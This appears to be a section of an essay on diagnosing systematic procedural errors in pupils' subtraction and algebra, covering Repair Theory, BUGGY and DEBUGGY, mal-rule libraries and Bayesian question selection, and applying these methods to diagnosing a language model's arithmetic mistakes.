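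A program that generated every possible procedure would include all the observed bugs and explain nothing. Brown and VanLehn therefore set a second requirement, that the theory must not generate star-bugs. These are procedures so absurd that experienced diagnosticians agree no pupil will ever use them. (The name comes from linguistics, where an asterisk marks a sentence that no speaker would accept.)

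One star-bug borrows correctly from zeros but doesn't reduce any other digit it borrows from, so it gives 2787 for 3075 − 1298. Deleting the rule for ordinary borrowing would produce this bug. Brown and VanLehn therefore don't allow a general rule to be deleted while a special case of it remains, reasoning that pupils learn the general rule first. Other star-bugs were harder to exclude. The critic against gaps blocks the star-bug in which a pupil borrows, forgets to add the ten and leaves the column blank, but it also blocks the bug in the first row of the table, which real pupils have.

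The theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were known bugs, one was correct subtraction, one was a star-bug and ten had never been observed. With the star-bug, a pupil can borrow even across zeros but only ever answers the units column. When Brown and VanLehn first tested the theory in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs, but five or six of the others turned up in pupils' work over the next three months. These later discoveries are the best evidence for the theory, because they could not have influenced its design.

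Its coverage was poor, however, at only 21 of the 89 bugs then known. Brown and VanLehn could raise the figure to 43 by letting certain conditions, such as a zero in the top row, trigger an impasse anywhere in the procedure. They rejected this extension because they had picked its nine conditions to fit the catalogue. It also generated about 180 procedures, and they didn't know how many of those were absurd. The share that were known bugs fell from 64% to 24%.

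Some of the missing bugs seem to depend on how pupils were taught. A pupil with the bug Always-Borrow-Left takes every borrow from the leftmost column and answers 733 − 216 with 427. VanLehn notes that all the textbooks used by the pupils in his sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the leftmost column is also the next one to the left, so the pupils could not tell which description was meant. Deleting parts of a correct procedure cannot produce this bug, but someone who knows the teaching examples could predict it.

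Young and O'Shea (1981) used a simpler method. They also wrote subtraction as a set of rules, and modelled errors by leaving rules out or adding rules from other arithmetic tasks. On more than 1,500 problems done by 10-year-olds, their model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, excluding mistakes in single-digit facts. This share of errors can't be compared directly with Repair Theory's 21 of 89 bugs, because a few common bugs can cause most of the errors in a class. Brown and VanLehn objected that most possible edits to the rules produce behaviour no pupil would show, so the researcher has to choose the right ones, and the real explanation lies in the informal reasons for that choice.

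### Mal-rules in algebra

Researchers also tried rule-editing on algebra. Sleeman (1984), in *Mis-generalization*, studied incorrect rules, or mal-rules, in the work of 14- and 15-year-olds. Many were correct rules with one step left out or replaced. A pupil who forgets to divide turns 4X = 6 into X = 6. Another moves a term across the equals sign without changing its sign, so 6X = 3X + 12 becomes 9X = 12. Pupils also had a sense of what an answer should look like, similar to the critics in Repair Theory. For example, Sleeman never saw a pupil write "X = 6/", although leaving out a different part of the division would produce it.

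One pupil went from 6X = 3X + 12 straight to 2X = 9. The pupil would get this result by reading 6X as 6 + X and 3X as 3 + X, then moving an X to the other side without changing its sign. When Sleeman asked, the pupil said only that it was all done in one step. Sleeman called such errors parsing mal-rules because the pupil has misread the notation before applying any rule.

Sleeman thought many of these errors came from pupils inferring rules from worked examples. A pupil who sees 3X = 6 become X = 6/3 may conclude that the rule is to divide the number on the right by the number on the left, or to divide the larger by the smaller. The two rules give the same result until the pupil meets something like 6X = 3. Sleeman preferred this account to Repair Theory for many errors, partly because he doubted that all pupils would get stuck at the same points. His account suggests compiling a list of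 faulty procedures by looking at the examples a learner has seen and writing down every rule that fits them.

Sleeman's study also shows that a library can easily fail on new pupils. His program's list of mal-rules diagnosed most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds, but it left a high percentage of errors undiagnosed among 24 pupils a year younger. He had to work through their papers by hand and interview them. A library compiled from children's errors may fail in the same way on a language model, which learned from very different material.

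### A library for school mathematics

*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) updates the method with 101 mal-rules taken from 67 sources in education research, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to early algebra. Each mal-rule is a small software module that contains a problem generator, a correct algorithm, a faulty algorithm and tests. For every problem, the module writes out a correct solution and a faulty one step by step. The generator chooses numbers that trigger the fault, so a module for a borrowing error produces only subtractions that require borrowing.

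The modules use 498 problem templates in total, and most mal-rules have several. One mal-rule replaces √(a² + b²) with a + b. It gives 13 for √(x² + 25) at x = 8, and 11 for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north. Varying the template can show whether a diagnosis covers the procedure or only one type of question.

Chen and colleagues used the library to test nine open language models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, all much less capable than today's best. Given one wrong answer from a student, a model had to predict the same student's answer to another problem. The "student" was always the faulty algorithm, which makes no random errors and never changes its method, so real pupils would be harder to predict.

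On average the models predicted 56% of the wrong answers when the new problem had the same template and 40% when it had a different one. Seeing the student's working raised these figures to 65% and 46%. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 61% on different templates with the working shown. When the models instead had to apply a verbal description of the mal-rule, they predicted only 32%, worse than from a single example. Chen and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "distribute the square root" doesn't specify exactly where the faulty step goes. Training to give correct answers may also make models less likely to produce wrong ones. In either case, an overseer who asks a language model to predict a bug's effects would do better to give it worked examples, or to run the bug as a program.

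Chen and colleagues emphasise that the models solved 66% of the problems correctly, a higher success rate than they achieved when predicting wrong answers. That comparison is unreliable because 66% is very low for school mathematics. The two gpt-oss models both scored 65%, although one has six times as many parameters as the other, and both were better at predicting wrong answers on the same template than at giving correct ones. Some of the problems or the automatic marking are probably faulty.

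A perfect score on prediction may not be possible either, because one example often fits several mal-rules. One mal-rule in the library is to always divide the larger number by the smaller. A student who follows it when sharing 4 cookies among 6 children gives each child 1.5 cookies. A student who always divides the second number by the first would give the same answer. For 8 cookies and 4 children, however, the first student would answer 2 and the second would answer 0.5.

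These results concern how language models diagnose students' errors. The study didn't test whether the models' own mistakes follow any of the 101 mal-rules. The library could still supply candidate rules for such a test, since anyone can run it on problems that a model gets wrong.

### What a list requires

Every method here except inferring rules from examples starts from a correct procedure, and the choice of procedure affects which bugs can be derived. For example, one common way to borrow across a zero changes the zero directly to 9, while another changes it to 10 and later reduces it to 9. A pupil who forgets the later reduction answers 604 − 235 with 379 instead of 369. Brown and VanLehn could derive this bug from the second version of subtraction but not from the first. The problem is worse with a language model, which may have learned a method that no school teaches. Edits to the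 school method could then miss its fault. For a task with no agreed correct procedure, such as judging an author's age from a text, these methods have no procedure to start from.

The language used to write the list must also be able to express each fault. Brown and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 9s that look like 7s and then misreads them. A network for addition can represent this bug only if copying out the problem is one of its subprocedures. Similarly, rules for transforming equations can't describe Sleeman's parsing errors, in which a pupil misreads the equation. Brown and VanLehn explain that this is partly why the group wrote the original BUGGY catalogue in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. Writing such catalogues by hand is slow, and *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* describes a system that instead constructs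 faulty procedures from the answers of about 300 students.

A powerful language, however, makes it easy to write a rule that fits any set of errors. Llama's mistakes with decimals are an example. Pupils have long been known to read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, but this bug fits Llama's answers on only two of Sandoval's five pairs, 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11. In both pairs, one number has 11 after the decimal point, so a rule that reads those digits as a whole number only when they are 11 fits all five answers. So far this rule is little more than a restatement of the two errors, but it also predicts that the model will judge 5.11 larger than 5.8, which someone could check.

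## Inferring the faulty procedure from a set of answers

A diagnostician comparing the answers from candidate procedures with a pupil's answers shouldn't require a perfect match, because pupils also make slips. If several candidates reproduce most of the pupil's answers, the next question should be one for which they produce different answers. Between 1978 and 1982, researchers automated both the matching and the choice of questions for subtraction, first in a diagnostic version of BUGGY and then in DEBUGGY and the interactive program IDEBUGGY.

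### One wrong answer and four candidates

Suppose a pupil answers 50 − 17 with 47 instead of 33. A pupil with the Smaller-From-Larger bug would give this answer by taking 0 from 7 in the units column. So would a pupil with the bug that Brown and VanLehn list as 0 − N = N, who copies down the bottom digit whenever the top digit is zero but otherwise subtracts correctly. The pupil may also know the correct procedure and have slipped. A fourth candidate is Borrow-From-Zero, in which the pupil changes a zero to 9 but doesn't then borrow from the next column. The table gives each candidate's predicted answers to five questions.

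| Question | Correct procedure | Smaller-From-Larger | 0 − N = N | Borrow-From-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 − 17 | 33 | 47 | 47 | 33 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| 64 − 21 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 305 − 148 | 157 | 243 | 157 | 257 |
| 3050 − 1287 | 1763 | 2237 | 1777 | 2763 |

Asking 64 − 21 next would be pointless, since every candidate gives 43. The question 52 − 17 separates the two bugs that fit 47, because only Smaller-From-Larger gives a wrong answer. The question 305 − 148 also separates them, and it exposes Borrow-From-Zero as well. All four candidates give different answers to 3050 − 1287, so one long question can replace several short ones, but its extra columns create more chances for a slip.

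Bayes' rule turns these comparisons into probabilities:

P(candidate | answer) = P(candidate) × P(answer | candidate) / P(answer)

The prior, P(candidate), is the candidate's probability before the pupil answers. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) includes a table of common bugs, which lists 124 cases of Smaller-From-Larger, 40 of 0 − N = N and 15 of Borrow-From-Zero. Suppose the pupil has a 40% chance of knowing the correct procedure, and the three bugs share the other 60% in those proportions. Suppose also that the pupil slips on 10% of questions, and that a slip is equally likely to produce any of 20 other answers. Each candidate then gives its predicted answer with probability 0.9 and each of the 20 others with probability 0.005.

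For Smaller-From-Larger, the answer 47 gives 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.378. The products for all four candidates add up to 0.497, so the new probability is 0.378 / 0.497, or 76%. The last column shows what happens if the pupil then answers 52 − 17 with 35.

| Candidate | Prior | After 50 − 17 = 47 | After 52 − 17 = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller-From-Larger | 42% | 76.0% | 1.7% |
| 0 − N = N | 13% | 23.5% | 96.4% |
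| Borrow-From-Zero | 5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct procedure | 40% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

After the answer 47, Smaller-From-Larger leads only because it is the more common bug. It and 0 − N = N predict 47 equally well, so the answer can't change the ratio of their probabilities. The answer 35 then puts 0 − N = N ahead, whereas 45 would have raised Smaller-From-Larger to 99.8%. The priors matter much less by this point. If the three bugs had started out equally likely, 0 − N = N would still have ended at 98%.

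Diagnosticians can choose the next question by its expected information gain, the average amount its answer will reduce their uncertainty. After the answer 47, the uncertainty is 0.83 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If we ignore slips, asking 52 − 17 would remove 0.79 bits on average, 3050 − 1287 would remove all 0.83, and 64 − 21 would remove none.

This method assumes that the true procedure is on the list. Brown and VanLehn's catalogue contains another bug that fits 47, in which the pupil copies the bottom digit under a zero and writes 0 in any other column that needs borrowing. This pupil would answer 52 − 17 with 40. None of the four candidates predicts 40, so 40 has a probability of 0.005 under each and the percentages don't change. Smaller-From-Larger would remain the favourite at 76%, although it is wrong. A diagnostician should also check whether any candidate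 made the answer likely. If none did, the pupil has either slipped or has a bug that isn't on the list. A similar question can help show which; for example, a pupil with this bug would answer 74 − 28 with 50.

### Correct answers as evidence

The answer that settled the example, 35, was correct. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a benchmark for AI tutors. One task presents a pupil's answers to eight subtraction questions, and six of the answers are wrong. Smaller-From-Larger reproduces all eight. The two correct answers are to the only questions that need no borrowing, as the bug predicts.

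Carelessness is a poor explanation for this pattern. If six errors fell at random among eight questions, the chance that they would leave exactly those two questions correct is 1 in 28, even before considering the digits of the wrong answers. Trouble with zeros alone can't explain the pattern either, because three of the wrong answers are on questions without a zero. To pass, the AI tutor has to state the column rule, cite the correct answers as evidence and reject the explanation about zeros. Saying that the pupil has a problem with borrowing is not enough, because it doesn't predict any digits. The pupil is invented and never makes random mistakes, so real worksheets would be harder to diagnose.

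### Combinations of bugs

Pupils often have several bugs at once, and the combined effect of two bugs can differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987) gives an example that combines Smaller-From-Larger with 0 − N = 0, a bug where the pupil writes 0 whenever the top digit is zero.

| Question | Smaller-From-Larger alone | 0 − N = 0 alone | Both bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
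| 50 − 28 | 38 | 30 | 30 |
| 712 − 56 | 744 | 706 | 744 |

(VanLehn prints 756 for one of these answers, but the rule he describes gives 706.) Neither bug alone explains the answers 30 and 744 from the same pupil. The bug 0 − N = 0 causes an error on 712 − 56 only because borrowing turns the 1 in the tens column into a 0. A pupil who also has Smaller-From-Larger never borrows, so the 1 never becomes a 0.

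BUGGY handled combinations by treating every pair of bugs as an extra bug. It had 55 bugs, which VanLehn counts as 55², or 3,025, pairs. Before any pupil took the test, the program ran all of these on the first problem and grouped them by answer. It then divided each group by its answers to the next problem, and so on, to build a decision tree. Even a microcomputer could then follow a pupil's answers through the tree to a diagnosis. Ideally each path led to a single diagnosis, but a short test that achieves this is very hard to write. A slip could lead down the wrong path, so BUGGY searched the tree for a diagnosis that required as few slips as possible.

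When Burton analysed tests by hand, he found pupils with four bugs at once. VanLehn estimates that BUGGY would have needed about 55⁴, or 9 million, combinations to cover these pupils, and a tree with trillions of nodes. His figures count different orders of the same bugs separately. If order is ignored, 55 bugs form 1,485 pairs and 341,055 sets of four, which a current computer could test one by one. But the number of sets grows quickly with the size of the library. DEBUGGY's 104 bugs can form 4.6 million sets of four and 92 million sets of five.

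DEBUGGY could diagnose four or five bugs at once because it built combinations only as it needed them. It started with a small set of bugs, perhaps ten, that each reproduced some of the pupil's answers. It paired these, and also used a stored list of bugs that are hard to spot because other bugs often hide them. From the resulting 200 or so combinations, it kept those that best matched the pupil's answers, combined them again, and stopped when the match no longer improved.

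This search is fast, but it can miss the right combination if one of the bugs leaves no evidence of its own in the answers. Scott (1995) reports that Burton called this "hiding". The stored list helps only with bugs that researchers already know to be hard to spot.

A bug missing from the library causes a worse problem. VanLehn warns that the program will then try to fit the answers with a combination of other bugs and may misdiagnose the pupil completely. When researchers added bugs predicted by Repair Theory to DEBUGGY's library and reanalysed pupils' tests, the new bugs fitted some of the answers much better. A diagnosis that needs four bugs to explain one worksheet may therefore mean that the library lacks a single bug that would explain it.

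BUGGY and DEBUGGY both worked from a fixed test, while IDEBUGGY chose each question based on the pupil's answers so far. It tried to construct a problem for which each remaining diagnosis predicted a different answer. If it couldn't find one within a set amount of effort, it used the best problem it had found. VanLehn writes that this approach can be highly accurate with far fewer questions than a fixed test, but pupils sometimes had to wait too long for the next problem.

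### Building the procedure from its parts

Another way to cope with missing bugs is to construct the faulty procedure from smaller parts. Langley and colleagues gave a program called ACM seven basic steps, such as adding ten to a digit, finding the difference between two digits and moving to the next column. For each problem, ACM searched for sequences of steps that produce the pupil's answer. It then looked for conditions that would explain when the pupil uses each step.

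In one example, the pupil correctly answers 647 − 45 with 602, but answers 885 − 297 with 612 instead of 588. ACM finds that the pupil could have got 612 by calculating 7 − 5, 9 − 8 and 8 − 2. It then compares possible conditions for subtracting one digit from another. Over the two problems, the digit being subtracted from is the larger one in six of seven cases, but it is in the top row in only three. ACM therefore drops the condition about rows and keeps the one about size, which amounts to the Smaller-From-Larger bug, inferred without needing an entry for it in a library.

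A four-column problem needs at least seven steps, with about ten options at each step. Langley and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search for the right sequence of steps would take more than eleven days. They ruled out steps that seemed psychologically implausible, which left about three options at a time and cut the search to about a minute. Because of these exclusions, ACM can't represent some real bugs, including one in which the pupil borrows from the bottom number. They tested ACM on eleven common procedures, with twenty problems each, and it produced plausible models of all of them. But they had generated the answers by applying each procedure perfectly, so the test doesn't show how well ACM would do with real pupils.

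*Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* tested a later system of this kind on real answers. The system uses program synthesis, which searches for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Here the inputs are arithmetic problems, the outputs are a pupil's answers, and the program must combine basic skills. Erik Andersen, one of the researchers, stresses in THE Journal's *What Was That Math Student Thinking?* (2018) that they did not give the computer the right answers.

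Only 13% of the data showed clear systematic mistakes. The system reproduced 86% of the answers with such mistakes. Of its results, 77% at least partly matched a known misconception and 53% matched one exactly. A program can therefore reproduce a pupil's answers without matching any known misconception. Some of these programs may describe real bugs that nobody had catalogued, while others may produce the same answers by a different procedure from the pupil's. In a separate test with 29 participants, the system demonstrated faulty procedures to an educator as successfully as a human expert did.

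Constructing procedures makes it less likely that the actual bug is missing from the candidates, but leaves more candidates to tell apart. VanLehn calculates that ACM can represent about A × 2^P bugs, where A is the number of actions and P the number of conditions it can test. With seven actions and ten conditions, that is more than 7,000 bugs. He expects such a system to need much more data than one that chooses from a library. This is a good reason to keep some answers out of the search and use them to test the procedure it finds.

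### Keeping several diagnoses open

Sometimes the sensible result is a short list of diagnoses. In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) propose a system for algebra that produces such a list and then asks a question to narrow it down. Their main example is a pupil who evaluates (−2)² as −4. The pupil may have read the expression as −(2²), or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Asking a language model to think longer about this one answer can't determine which error the pupil made, because Xu and Yu show that reasoning based only on the question and the answer adds no information about the pupil.

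To produce the list, a language model scores every candidate misconception, and algebra software checks whether the candidate gives the pupil's answer. The system then uses a technique called conformal prediction, which sets a cutoff from earlier answers whose causes are known and keeps every candidate that meets it. If the cutoff is set for 90%, then in each area of the curriculum the list will include the true cause in at least 90% of cases on average. This guarantee holds only if the new pupils are statistically similar to the earlier ones. It also doesn't mean that a list with a single candidate is 90% likely to be right.

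When the list contains several candidates, the system looks for a change to one number in the question that would make the candidates and the correct procedure all give different answers. Changing the base to make (−3)² works, because the correct answer is 9, the sign error gives −9 and the multiplication error gives −6. Changing the exponent to make (−2)³ doesn't work, because a pupil who misreads the sign gets the correct answer, −8. If the pupil's answer matches none of the predictions, the system makes no diagnosis and requests more evidence or a teacher's help. That would be the right response to the pupil who answered 52 − 17 with 40.

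Different bugs can easily give the same answer when the numbers in a problem are small. In (2x − 1)/3 − 1 = (x + 2)/3, the correct solution is x = 6. A pupil who forgets to multiply the 1 outside the fraction by 3 gets 4, and so does a pupil who gets the sign of the 1 in the numerator wrong. Xu and Yu tried 54 combinations of small numbers in equations of this form, and these two bugs gave the same wrong answer in 12 of them.

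They also derive a formula for how many separating questions are enough to reach a chosen level of confidence. For four equally likely candidates, a 10% slip rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives six questions, but three are enough under the same assumptions, because the true candidate will match at least two of the three answers 97% of the time.

There is no evidence yet on how well the system works. Xu and Yu withdrew their results tables because their code had filled in fixed numbers instead of calculating them. They also found that only seven of their 28 candidate rules were consistent with the published descriptions of the misconceptions, and the system's coverage guarantee is of little use if the labels it relies on are wrong.

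### Questioning a language model

Xu and Yu's formula assumes that the pupil's procedure stays the same and that slips on different questions are independent. These assumptions are doubtful for a child, who may get tired or learn something during the test, but they are easier to satisfy with a language model. An overseer can use one fixed version of the model and ask every question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The overseer should also keep the instructions and sampling settings the same, and should turn off any calculator or code tool unless the error occurs when the model is using it.

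The overseer can then write each candidate as a program, run all of them on thousands of generated problems, and select the problems on which they disagree. The test can include more questions than a person would have the patience to answer. It can also include problems that every candidate gets right, such as 64 − 21. If the model gets some of these wrong, it is either slipping or following a procedure that isn't on the list, so they provide a rough estimate of the slip rate. The priors also need to change, because the frequencies of bugs among schoolchildren are weak evidence of their frequencies in language models. Equal priors are a reasonable start.

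However, the questions must be different. The overseer will be far too confident in the result if each repeat of one question counts as separate evidence in Bayes' rule, because something peculiar to that question may have caused all the answers.

Llama's errors with decimals show how to choose the questions. The rule about decimals of 11 fits all five of Sandoval's pairs, but so does a rule about the whole-number part, which was 9 or more in both pairs the model got wrong and 8 or less in the three it got right. That leaves four possible rules, which two new questions can distinguish.

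| When the model reads the decimals as a whole number | Larger of 5.8 and 5.11 | Larger of 9.8 and 9.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Only when they are 11 | 5.11 | 9.8 |
| Only when the part before the point is 9 or more | 5.8 | 9.12 |
| When either condition holds | 5.11 | 9.12 |
| Only when both conditions hold | 5.8 | 9.8 |

Neither question is among Sandoval's five pairs. An overseer should ask many of each kind, such as 4.7 against 4.11 and 12.6 against 12.13, in the prompt format that produced the original errors. If the model answers all of these correctly, it may be following the last rule, or it may follow no general rule and fail only on two particular pairs. Questions such as 9.7 against 9.11 and 12.8 against 12.11 would help distinguish these explanations, since a model following the last rule would get both wrong. But if the model switches between procedures, no single rule will fit its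 answers, however many questions the overseer asks.

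## What answers alone cannot settle

Pupils switch between procedures too, sometimes in the middle of a test. DEBUGGY couldn't diagnose the ones who did because it looked only for bugs that lasted the whole test. Researchers found several other limits to diagnosing pupils from their answers. Some matter less for a language model, which can be asked any number of questions, but others apply to any diagnosis that relies on answers.

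### How many pupils got a diagnosis

VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives figures for two sets of subtraction tests, 1,013 from a study called Southbay and 134 from a smaller study. DEBUGGY analysed both sets, and human analysts also went through the smaller one by hand. (The 134 appear in his tables as students, but 67 pupils took two tests each in that study, so he was probably counting tests.)

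| Result | Southbay, DEBUGGY | Smaller study, DEBUGGY | Smaller study, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 98 (10%) | 14 (10%) | 14 (10%) |
| Slips only | 198 (20%) | 41 (31%) | 61 (46%) |
| Bugs that lasted the whole test | 340 (34%) | 35 (26%) | 34 (25%) |
| Switching between bugs | not detectable | not detectable | 14 (10%) |
| No diagnosis | 377 (37%) | 44 (33%) | 11 (8%) |

DEBUGGY made no diagnosis for about a third of the tests in each set, mostly because the pupils had made too many slips. The human analysts diagnosed many more tests, but their extra diagnoses were of slips and switching, and they found no more of the stable bugs than the program did. Each question on one day's test closely matched one on the other day's, so the analysts could recognise slips more easily by checking whether a pupil made the same error twice. VanLehn still uses DEBUGGY's results as the standard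 in the rest of the study, reasoning that his hope of finding bugs that confirm his theory could bias his own diagnoses but not the program's.

Most of the tests that the human analysts couldn't diagnose were too short to show which of several explanations was right. A few pupils seemed to give up partway through and finish with a quick, faulty procedure, and others seemed to have copied from a neighbour. The figures also depend on when pupils take the test. These pupils were near the end of third grade. Early in that year, more than half of pupils have bugs, because the lessons haven't yet covered much of the test and pupils have to improvise.

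Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that such programs failed for about half of the children analysed. (This is John Burton, not the Richard Burton who wrote DEBUGGY.) They also found no relation between diagnoses based on error patterns and a broader clinical assessment of what each child knew, and concluded that the clinical assessment was the better method. That may be right, but a lack of relation doesn't show which method is wrong, and the two may measure different things.

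With a language model, a hundred close variants of a question are usually enough to tell an occasional slip from a stable bug. But collecting more answers doesn't reveal a bug that nobody has thought of. By the end of the Southbay study, three analysts had examined the tests thoroughly and were confident they had missed few bugs, if any. VanLehn then added 44 bugs to DEBUGGY's library to cover procedures his theory had generated, and six of them turned up in the same tests, two of them seven times each.

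### Bugs that change overnight

The 67 pupils in the smaller study took their two tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. VanLehn compared each pupil's errors on the two days, looking for both bugs and impasses, points where a pupil gets stuck and has to improvise.

| Comparison of the two days | Pupils |
|---|---|
| No errors, or slips only | 35 |
| Same bugs on both days | 3 |
| Same impasses, with different improvisations | 12 |
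| Impasses on one day that were absent on the other | 13 |
| No diagnosis | 4 |

Of the 28 pupils with a bug or an impasse, only 3 had exactly the same bugs on both days, though some others kept one bug while another changed. Even a precise diagnosis from the first test would often have failed to predict the digits a pupil wrote on the second.

VanLehn replies that the underlying cause of the bugs is often stable. Suppose a pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero has to work out 507 − 28, which is 479. The units column needs a ten, but there are none in the tens column to borrow. The pupil may add the ten without taking it from anywhere, which leads to 489, or take it from the 5 in the hundreds column, which leads to 389. DEBUGGY lists these as two bugs, Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero. A pupil who answers 489 one day and 389 the next has changed bugs but still lacks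 the same step. VanLehn calls this bug migration. He gave the same explanation in a 1990 book, quoted in the online summary *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*.

The best evidence for this explanation is that Repair Theory predicted such migration before anyone had observed it. The explanation also fits the 12 pupils whose impasses stayed the same, but not the 13 whose impasses came and went, since a missing step should still be missing the next day. VanLehn counts these 13 pupils as unexplained.

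The explanation is also hard to test fully, because a pupil who can improvise differently at every impasse could give a great many different sets of answers. VanLehn's program Sierra simulates a pupil who learns subtraction from lessons and then takes a test. With migration allowed, a single incomplete procedure would have produced about 1.3 billion (20⁷) completed tests, many of them probably identical. VanLehn therefore turned migration off and checked only the predictions about stable bugs.

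The same problem occurs in algebra. Scott's *MADLab* cites work on mal-rules by Payne and Squibb, who found that students who showed signs of a particular bug did not show it consistently. Scott mentions interactions between several bugs as another possible explanation.

A fixed version of a language model does not learn or forget from one day to the next, so this kind of change matters only when the developer updates the model. But a model can switch procedures from one wording to the next, as Llama may be doing with 9.8 and 9.11, or from one random sample to the next.

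VanLehn's reply is a reason to look at where errors occur as well as at their exact digits. Suppose a model answers 507 − 28 with 489 in some samples and 389 in others, but always gets 547 − 28 right. No single bug would produce both wrong answers, but they would be poor evidence of random slips too, because the model fails only on the problem that requires borrowing from a zero. It is much less clear whether language models have anything like an impasse. A pupil who gets stuck can notice it and try something else, whereas a model produces the next token in the same way whether or not it has a usable procedure.

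### Bugs that hide other bugs

A pupil with the Smaller-From-Larger bug never borrows, so ordinary subtraction questions cannot show whether the pupil would also mishandle borrowing from a zero. The pupil answers 243 to 305 − 148 either way. If the pupil has both bugs and a teacher corrects the first, the pupil starts to borrow and answers 257, which looks to the teacher like a new mistake.

Scott uses the term masking more broadly, for cases where whether a pupil has a particular bug is not simply related to how well a diagnosis that includes it fits the answers. For example, adding a bug the pupil has to the diagnosis may make the fit worse until the diagnostician also adds another bug.

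If masking often makes diagnosis difficult, a simple search should often fail. Scott tested this on students' errors in Prolog, a programming language, by comparing a simple search called hillclimbing with more thorough ones. Hillclimbing repeatedly makes whichever single change to a diagnosis improves the fit most, so it can get stuck when two bugs explain the answers only in combination. It was adequate for the vast majority of cases, but the cases may have been too easy, and Scott concluded that they provided no real evidence either way about whether masking makes diagnosis harder. The choice of questions did affect the amount of masking, so a diagnostician has some control over it.

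Masking can occur in a language model as well, and it complicates repairs. Suppose a developer trains away one bug and a different error appears. The answers can't show whether the training caused the second error or uncovered it. The developer could go back to the original model and test the hidden step separately, for instance by asking it only to rewrite 305 so that the units column has an extra ten. But the model may compute this step differently when it does a full subtraction. If the developer knows which components produce the first bug, they can instead ablate those components in the original model and see whether the second error appears.

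### Rare bugs

DEBUGGY found bugs in 375 of the 1,147 tests in the two studies combined. The most common diagnosis, Smaller-From-Larger on its own, accounted for 103 of those tests, the second for 34 and the third for 13. VanLehn counted 134 different diagnoses, many of them combinations of bugs. Of the 134, 99 occurred only once.

Such one-off cases give a Good–Turing estimate of about 99/375, or 26%, for the chance that the next diagnosis will be a new one, assuming the next pupil comes from the same population. Many of the new diagnoses would probably be new combinations of known bugs, which DEBUGGY could construct. A different population is a bigger problem, as Sleeman found with younger pupils.

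For an overseer diagnosing a single model, how many questions trigger a bug matters more than how many other models share it. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing a bug that affects one question in 10,000. Asking more questions works well in arithmetic, where a calculator can check the answers, but it is much less practical for research problems like those in TheoPhysEval, whose answer key needed correcting.

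### Whether diagnosis improved teaching

In *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) tested whether diagnosing a student's error helps a tutor correct it. Some tutors identified the error and explained why it was wrong (model-based remediation). Others explained only the correct procedure, regardless of the type of error (reteaching). According to Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, the two methods worked equally well, and both worked better than no help. The researchers concluded that ordinary teaching software would be as effective as software that diagnoses errors, at least when the teaching consists mainly of rules and procedures.

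Nicolson disagreed and ran a trial with SUMIT, a tutoring program for school arithmetic that comes with or without diagnosis. The trial split a class of nine-year-olds into two groups with matched scores on a subtraction test, and each child had two half-hour sessions with one version. When a child entered a wrong digit, the diagnostic version suggested a likely cause, such as a forgotten carry. The other version told the child to try again, and normally explained the correct step only after three errors.

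Test scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations in the group with diagnosis and 0.30 in the group without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number of bugs did fall significantly more in the group with diagnosis. Nicolson points out that the trial covered one class in one school and that a few children account for the results. One of them went from 5 correct answers out of 30 to a perfect score. Nicolson also considers diagnosis less important than practising with the program at all.

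Nicolson counted every error as a bug except mistakes in single-digit arithmetic, and even included errors that fitted no category. A lower bug count means fewer procedural errors, but it doesn't show that any stable faulty procedure disappeared. The children with the diagnostic version also got specific help after their first error instead of their third, which may explain part of the difference.

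*Designing Adaptive Instructional Environments* (Durlach and Ray, 2011) lists feedback tailored to the learner's error among the five techniques most likely to make adaptive teaching software effective. Durlach and Ray consider it well established that such feedback is better than telling learners only whether they were right. Sleeman and colleagues compared diagnosis with a full explanation of the correct method, so the two findings don't conflict. The review is a poor basis for estimating the size of the benefit, because the 20 papers it relies on all had positive results and many of the experiments combined several techniques.

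Reteaching a pupil is like training a language model further on correct examples, which requires no diagnosis. The trials with pupils give some reason to try this first, although children and neural networks may respond very differently. But the trials measured only whether the pupils improved. An overseer also needs to predict which other questions the model will get wrong, and to find out whether training removed the faulty procedure or only corrected answers to questions similar to the training examples. Diagnosis could be worth the effort for these purposes even if retraining without it corrects errors just as well.

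### Different procedures with identical answers

Collecting more answers can't distinguish two procedures that always produce the same ones. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes this problem in PIXIE, a tutoring program that compares a student's answer with the answers that known mal-rules (incorrect rules) produce. Two of PIXIE's candidate methods gave the same answer to 3x + 4x = 21 but different answers to 6x + 3x = 36. Another pair gave the same answers whatever numbers the question contained.

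Subtraction with negative results is a simple example. One pupil answers 3 − 8 with 5 because they swap the numbers. Another correctly works out −5 and then leaves off the minus sign. The two pupils will give the same answer to every question of this form, but a question such as 3 − 8 + 10 may still distinguish them. The pupil who swaps the numbers gets 5 + 10 = 15. The other gets the correct answer, 5, if they drop the minus sign only when writing down a final answer. Such a question is worth looking for before concluding that answers can't distinguish two procedures.

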